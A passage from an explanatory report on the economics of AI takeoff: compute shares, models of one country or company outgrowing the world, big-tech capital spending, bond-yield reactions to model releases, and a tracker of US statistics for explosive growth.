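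According to Epoch AI's estimates, Dean's forecast of OpenAI's compute was almost exactly right for the first year. OpenAI's share of the world's compute was somewhat higher than forecast because the world had fewer chips than Dean expected. If Anthropic's revenue is no higher in the fourth quarter than in the third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, slightly above the forecast for the leader.

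But the forecast scenario did not include a change of leader. By mid-2026, the developer with the most revenue was probably not the one that had the most compute at the end of 2025. Dean's single curve describes whichever company is ahead, so it can fit well even if no company stays ahead.

The forecast also predicts that leading developers will gain much more on other users of compute than on each other. The share of the world's compute that Google uses to develop advanced AI rises from 6% to 16%, while OpenAI's rises from 5% to 20%. OpenAI would go from slightly behind Google to 25% ahead. Most of the two companies' growth in share comes from smaller companies and other users, whose share falls from 23% to 11% in the United States and from 18% to 11% in the rest of the world.

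### One country outgrowing the rest of the world

In an essay it describes as speculative, Forethought asks whether a country that leads in AI could outgrow all others combined. The essay leaves out military intervention and assumes that growth accelerates once AI can do both cognitive and physical work, so that larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

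The lead widens faster when the feedback is stronger. Forethought's charts make the growth rate proportional to output, which corresponds to ω = 1 in the equation for accelerating growth. Suppose one country's economy is twice as large as another's, and the smaller one initially grows by 30% a year. The larger one then starts at 60% a year, and its lead goes from 2:1 to 4:1 in 13 months. If ω is 0.1, the larger economy starts at only 32%, and its lead takes 16 years to reach 4:1. By then the smaller economy has grown about 700-fold, far more than the hundredfold growth that Erdil and Besiroglu think land and energy would allow. Growth could therefore accelerate and still reach physical limits before any country became dominant.

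#### Trade and dependence on suppliers

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large as the US economy and would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Forethought thinks this is plausible for the United States because Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the industrial revolution. An eightfold increase in the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's would raise the US share from 25% to about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

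No country makes everything it needs to keep growing. To produce advanced chips without trade, the United States would have to develop its own replacement for the most advanced lithography machines, which are made by the Dutch company ASML. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its earlier level, so a country that produced more than half of world output still does. If that country's economy doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in about 19 months. It could also avoid the fall in output by ending trade gradually.

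The example depends on everyone losing the same share of output. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production and the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output. A country that leads in AI software but imports many of its chips and machines could well lose a larger share than the others.

#### Imitation and political response

Forethought finds imitation the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy technology that the leading country has to discover. AI would also be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. For example, American AI might direct German workers to build robots in German factories, which would then build more robots there. If several AI companies competed for this business, the German firms could keep most of the gains.

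To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales abroad. It would also have to block spying and hacking, and keep other countries from taking apart any chips or robots they obtained. Automated research might reduce leaks, because fewer people would know the important secrets. Even so, Forethought thinks the United States would need more coordination than it has today. Forethought thinks the most likely route is an alliance that extends existing chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

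Members of such an alliance might hesitate because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a binding agreement could overcome this fear. A single country would face less of this risk, since its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

An economic lead could become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources in space. Far more energy is available there than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's resources and keep that share even after technology stopped improving and other countries caught up technologically. This would preserve an existing lead, but it would create one only if the race for resources favoured whoever was ahead.

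#### When reinvestment alone is enough

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing blocs. A lead in AI technology raises income, income buys hardware, and using more hardware improves the technology through experience. Imitation and competing investment meanwhile erode both the technology lead and the hardware lead. When hardware limits the use of AI and other capital adjusts quickly, reinvestment widens the gap if

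β·μ > e₁·(e₂ − μ)

where μ is the effect of the income gap on hardware, β the effect of hardware on technology, and e₁ and e₂ the yearly rates at which the technology and hardware leads erode. (Sytsma writes the erosion rates as negative numbers.) If both leads erode by 20% a year and μ is 0.1, which represents a wartime-scale effort costing about 10% of national output, β has to exceed 0.2. If μ is 0.003, closer to current spending, β has to exceed 13, while the highest value Sytsma considers is 1. At that level of spending, reinvestment could not sustain a lead against so much imitation.

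Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, while in about a fifth the two converged. The result depends mainly on whether a technology lead reinforces itself through AI research.

| Technology lead | Approximate number of runs | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces itself | 2,500 | 1,942 (78%) |
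| Erodes | 1,500 | 82 (5%) |

The approximate numbers follow from the range Sytsma chose, which makes a self-reinforcing lead more likely than an eroding one, so the overall figure of one half is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. In 80 of the 82 cases without self-reinforcing technology, reinvestment in hardware drove the divergence. The length of the initial head start mattered less. With fast-adjusting capital, extending it from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%.

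The cause of a lead also affects whether rivals can respond in time. Sytsma simulated restricting the leader's chips, infrastructure and AI progress once its income was five times the follower's. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs driven by reinvestment or by learning from use, but in only 6% of those with self-reinforcing technology. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace all human labour, and leaves out alliances and changes in institutions.

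### One company outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought considers it unlikely but possible that a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's cognitive labour. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, too much for one company to buy. In Forethought's example, a company starts with $1 trillion of robots and factories that can reproduce themselves. If they doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, as Forethought estimates they would soon after AI matches human abilities, they would be worth only $1.7 trillion in that time. Forethought later judged the faster case more plausible, because software might improve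 dramatically before the company began to build.

The nine months begin only after the company has acquired its first $1 trillion of capital, and it would have to keep its monopoly throughout. No model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index for that long since GPT-4. The company would also have to keep governments from intervening while it built an industrial base that could be used for military purposes.

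## Market prices and national statistics

A reinvestment loop that pays for itself can look much like a construction boom that investors fund in the hope of later returns, because in both cases firms spend a growing share of their investment on computing equipment. The table compares what an economist might see in each case without access to company accounts.

| Quantity | If AI output pays for new compute | If spending runs ahead of returns |
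|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of investment | Rises | Rises |
| Real interest rates | Rise | Rise if firms borrow heavily or savers expect to be much richer |
| Output growth | Rises and stays higher | Rises during construction, then drops back |
| Labour's share of income | Falls | Changes little |
| Return on computing capital as the stock grows | Stays high | Falls, or never covers the cost of the capital |

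Lasting growth, labour's share of income and the return on capital differ between the two cases. But growth and labour's share respond slowly, and national accounts don't report what AI chips earn. Investment and interest rates respond sooner, mainly because they depend on what people expect.

### Investment in computing

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compares the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with the US economy.

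| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by the five firms | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Relative to US output | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative to US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The percentages are approximate because the five firms also build abroad and spend some of the money on warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. Even so, the 2026 forecast is well above the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, about 1.5% of output.

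Spending on AI data centres raises measured output during construction by the same amount whether or not they later earn any revenue, though imported equipment does not count towards US output. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US output in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to an estimate that Wachter and Wachter cite.

Companies can buy AI chips with money from sources other than AI. Amazon can use money from its retail business, and Alphabet and Meta can use money from advertising. Oracle depends more on outside money. Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will invest $105 billion in 2027, more than the $90 billion of total revenue it expects for its 2027 fiscal year. In February 2026, Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme. Some of its customers also pay for chips in advance, and if those customers are AI developers, the money may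 come from their investors.

The five firms expect to invest $600 billion more in 2026 than they did in 2022. You and Bye's estimate of generative AI revenue, quoted earlier, was close to $200 billion a year. If the whole increase went to AI, the reinvestment rate would be about 300%, and a sector that finances itself cannot exceed 100%. This rough estimate leaves out what AI adds to advertising sales. It also compares this year's purchases with this year's revenue, although new chips generate most of their revenue later. If AI revenue tripled within a year, it would match the $600 billion. Buyers are therefore relying on future growth, which is uncertain.

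### Inferring productivity from firms' spending

Wachter and Wachter assume that the spending is rational and calculate how productive AI must be to justify it. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output is

Y = z^(1−α) K^α

where z is its productivity, K its capital and α one third. Firms add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return that investors require. The best amount of capital is then proportional to z, so a sector that wants 2.7 times as much capital must believe that its productivity is 2.7 times as high.

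To apply this, Wachter and Wachter treat the $155 billion of 2022 as replacement spending. With depreciation of 25% a year, it implies a capital stock of $620 billion. They assume that productivity jumped by a factor B before 2024 and that firms expanded at once. Spending from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars, is then

620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B)

The three terms in the brackets are the first year's replacements, the expansion itself, and three years of replacements for the larger stock. Actual and expected spending of $2,452 billion gives a B of about 2.7. The estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of that total. If spending in 2027 stayed at its 2026 level, B would be 2.4.

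The investment data therefore give the size of the boom but not the probability of another. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a further jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, because 50% represents the greatest uncertainty.

| Further booms by 2030 | Chance | Output added by AI | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

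Wachter and Wachter call the last case a "singularity", but 58% over seven years is only 6.8% a year. Even with ordinary growth added, this is far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

The yearly chance of a boom after 2030 is derived from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 index of large US companies were about 1% of the share price. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A boom raises productivity by 169%, so a yearly chance of 4% produces average growth of about 7%. This calculation attributes all of the market's dividend growth to AI. If two of the seven percentage points were ordinary growth, the chance would be 3%.

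#### What the method assumes about firms

The calculation assumes that managers maximise the value of their firms and invest until the last dollar just breaks even. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that it measures managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. Firms overbuilt fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, for example, because they misjudged demand. Firms can also invest too much when each expects to win most of the market. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm as if it were the only survivor. The implied jump in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Each firm would need a large jump to justify its own spending, but their plans may still conflict, since they cannot all win the same customers. Managers may instead be too cautious, in which case the method underestimates the boom.

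In the same model, expectations alone can drive a large increase in spending. When the chance of a boom rises to 50%, firms want 78% more capital before any boom has begun. In the version without delays, they invest $1.7 trillion in 2028 whether or not a boom follows, because they have to decide before they know. Investment that year therefore can't show an observer which case will occur. If no boom follows, about 40% of the firms' capital is surplus.

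The inferred jump in productivity is not evidence that AI pays for its chips, because the calculation assumes that the investment is worthwhile. Wachter and Wachter themselves describe "a productivity boom that is in investment data, but not yet in productivity data".

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices reflect the expectations of many more people than the managers who build data centres. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. They later developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

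The formula for saving derived earlier, rearranged for the interest rate r, gives the basic logic:

r = ρ + θ·g

Here ρ is impatience, θ is the dislike of uneven consumption, and g is the expected growth of consumption. With ρ at 2% and θ at 1, people who expect growth of 30% a year will save only if the real interest rate is at least 32%. Fear of human extinction also raises interest rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Chow and colleagues therefore expect high rates whether investors think AI will go well or badly.

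When the post was written, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. The post concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

A low rate is weaker evidence against a modest chance of a takeoff. Suppose a takeoff would make people so rich that the payment on a 30-year bond would be worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of this lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance raises the yield by 2.3 points. In spring 2026, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 2.7%. At that yield, investors could hardly have been confident of an early takeoff, but the effect of a 10% chance would be hard to distinguish from everything else that affects interest rates.

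Uncertainty weakens the signal further, because people who are unsure of their future income save more as a precaution. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the real interest rate is 3.6% without AI and only 4.2% in an economy that consists almost entirely of AI. If people are twice as averse to risk, the rate hardly rises.

Evidence on whether ordinary economic growth goes with higher real interest rates is mixed. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that Chow and colleagues found higher medium-term real rates in countries where actual and expected growth tend to be faster. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship.

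### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields moved when AI companies released new models. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks, with average declines of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outsiders often test models early.

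Many other events move bond yields, and the periods around different releases overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that splits each day's change in yields among all nearby releases. They then repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to see how often chance produced changes as large.

They also divided the releases by how forecasts on the site Metaculus changed. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of seeing such large changes by chance, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

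| Releases | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| The 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.7% | 4% |
| The 13 with later forecasts | 98% | 74% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and for releases that suggested faster progress. It is weaker in a second test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yields by up to 199 trading days. That test gives 3% and 12% for the 17 releases. Dropping any single release makes little difference, but dropping certain combinations of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant. Andrews and Farboodi found similar declines in an earlier version that covered only 2023 and 2024 releases.

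#### Reconciling the two results

In the theory that Chow and colleagues use, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that if slower growth were the only cause, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such revisions would add up to 1.5 points, most of the normal growth rate in a rich country. If the only cause were a lower chance of an extreme outcome, each release would have lowered the yearly chance by 0.098 points. Investors would then have started with a chance of at least 3% a year, which would have added more to real interest rates than the whole 2.7% yield of spring 2026. Neither explanation is easy to believe on its own. Greater uncertainty could also lower yields, but in Andrews and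 Farboodi's model it explains very little of the change.

Another explanation is that AI news may lead shareholders to expect gains while making workers fear for their wages. If the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer, they save more, and yields fall even though expected growth for the country rises. Yields can also fall because the gains go to rich owners who save much of them, as in Caballero's model. If investors thought wealth was shifting to shareholders, one would expect share prices to move consistently around the releases, but neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price did. However, share prices fluctuate so much that 30 releases might not be enough to detect a shift.

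In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fall when companies release closed models and rise when they release open-weight ones. Who benefits from each release could explain the difference, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. But the two kinds of release also differ in other ways that could explain it.

Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with incomes while most public spending does not. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4%, and lower yields by about 0.7 points. A 0.1-point fall in yields would therefore require investors to raise their growth forecast by less than 0.02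 points.

Wachter and Wachter also expect growth to reduce default risk, but by far less. They estimate that two extra points of growth would lower yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Kung and colleagues' figure is larger partly because it includes lower expected inflation and a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no change in the price of insurance against a US default, which also suggests that default risk is a small part of the explanation.

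None of these accounts directly explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the 13 "slower" releases were mildly good news, because forecasts on other Metaculus questions about AI improved around the time of those releases.

Bond yields indicate that investors take AI seriously, but not whether they expect faster growth. Yields are an even weaker guide to whether AI revenue covers the cost of chips. Lower yields make it slightly cheaper to borrow to build a data centre before the revenue arrives.

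### Stanford's tracker of national data

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* introduces a monthly tracker that checks US statistics for explosive growth. The lab has since renamed it from the Takeoff Tracker to the Transformation Tracker. Three of its 12 indicators come from William Nordhaus's 2021 paper, described earlier, and the others include interest rates and energy use.

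For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for fluctuations that last several periods. It then measures uncertainty with a bootstrap. It uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories and fits a new trend to each one, because the original trend might be inaccurate. From each new trend, it simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level.

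The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares the actual average over the past year with this range of simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and any other value is neutral. The lab's research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026, revised in August) gives the totals for May 2026, which match the individual readings below.

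| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; the 10-year real interest rate; growth in energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
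| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Five of the 12 indicators show mild or strong evidence, whereas about 2.4 would be expected to do so by chance if all 12 had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels.

Both strong readings come from trends that began long before generative AI. The lab compares today's values with 2010 levels, so an indicator that has risen steadily for decades can count as strong evidence without accelerating. The lab does this deliberately because it regards a continuing trend as evidence too. But a rising capital share, which means a falling labour share, would have produced this reading even without any AI data centres.

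Employment records show a change more clearly connected with AI, but it is too small to alter labour's share much. In the lab's payroll data, which cover 4.6 million workers, employment among those aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI since the release of ChatGPT, while it has grown by 2% a year in the least exposed. This age group made up only 7.4% of the sample. Across all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year even in the most exposed occupations. Economists still disagree about how much of the difference between occupations AI caused.

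Investment in information-processing equipment has soared, but this equipment has only returned to the share of the total equipment stock it had in the early 2000s. A stock changes more slowly than the purchases that add to it, and computers wear out quickly. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the AI sector accounted for 3.3% of US investment in 2022 but only 0.9% of the capital stock.

Neither measure of productivity growth shows a break from recent years. This is consistent with firms building ahead of returns, but also with a self-financing loop that is still too small to affect the national total.

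The lab left out one of Nordhaus's signs, the ratio of capital to output, which would come closer to distinguishing the two cases. This ratio is the inverse of *a*, the yield in the reinvestment formula. Nordhaus expected it to rise as the economy approached a singularity. The lab notes that it may rise while firms build ahead of automation but should fall once each unit of capital produces more, so a rise alone would be ambiguous. A ratio for AI capital alone would be more useful than one for the whole economy, but it would require separate figures for what that capital produces.

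Capital's share along the electronics supply chain measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier. At 100%, machines would be making machines without paid labour. In US data the share is flat or falling slightly, which gives no sign that electronics production is becoming less dependent on workers. But the indicator is a poor guide to AI chips, because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan.
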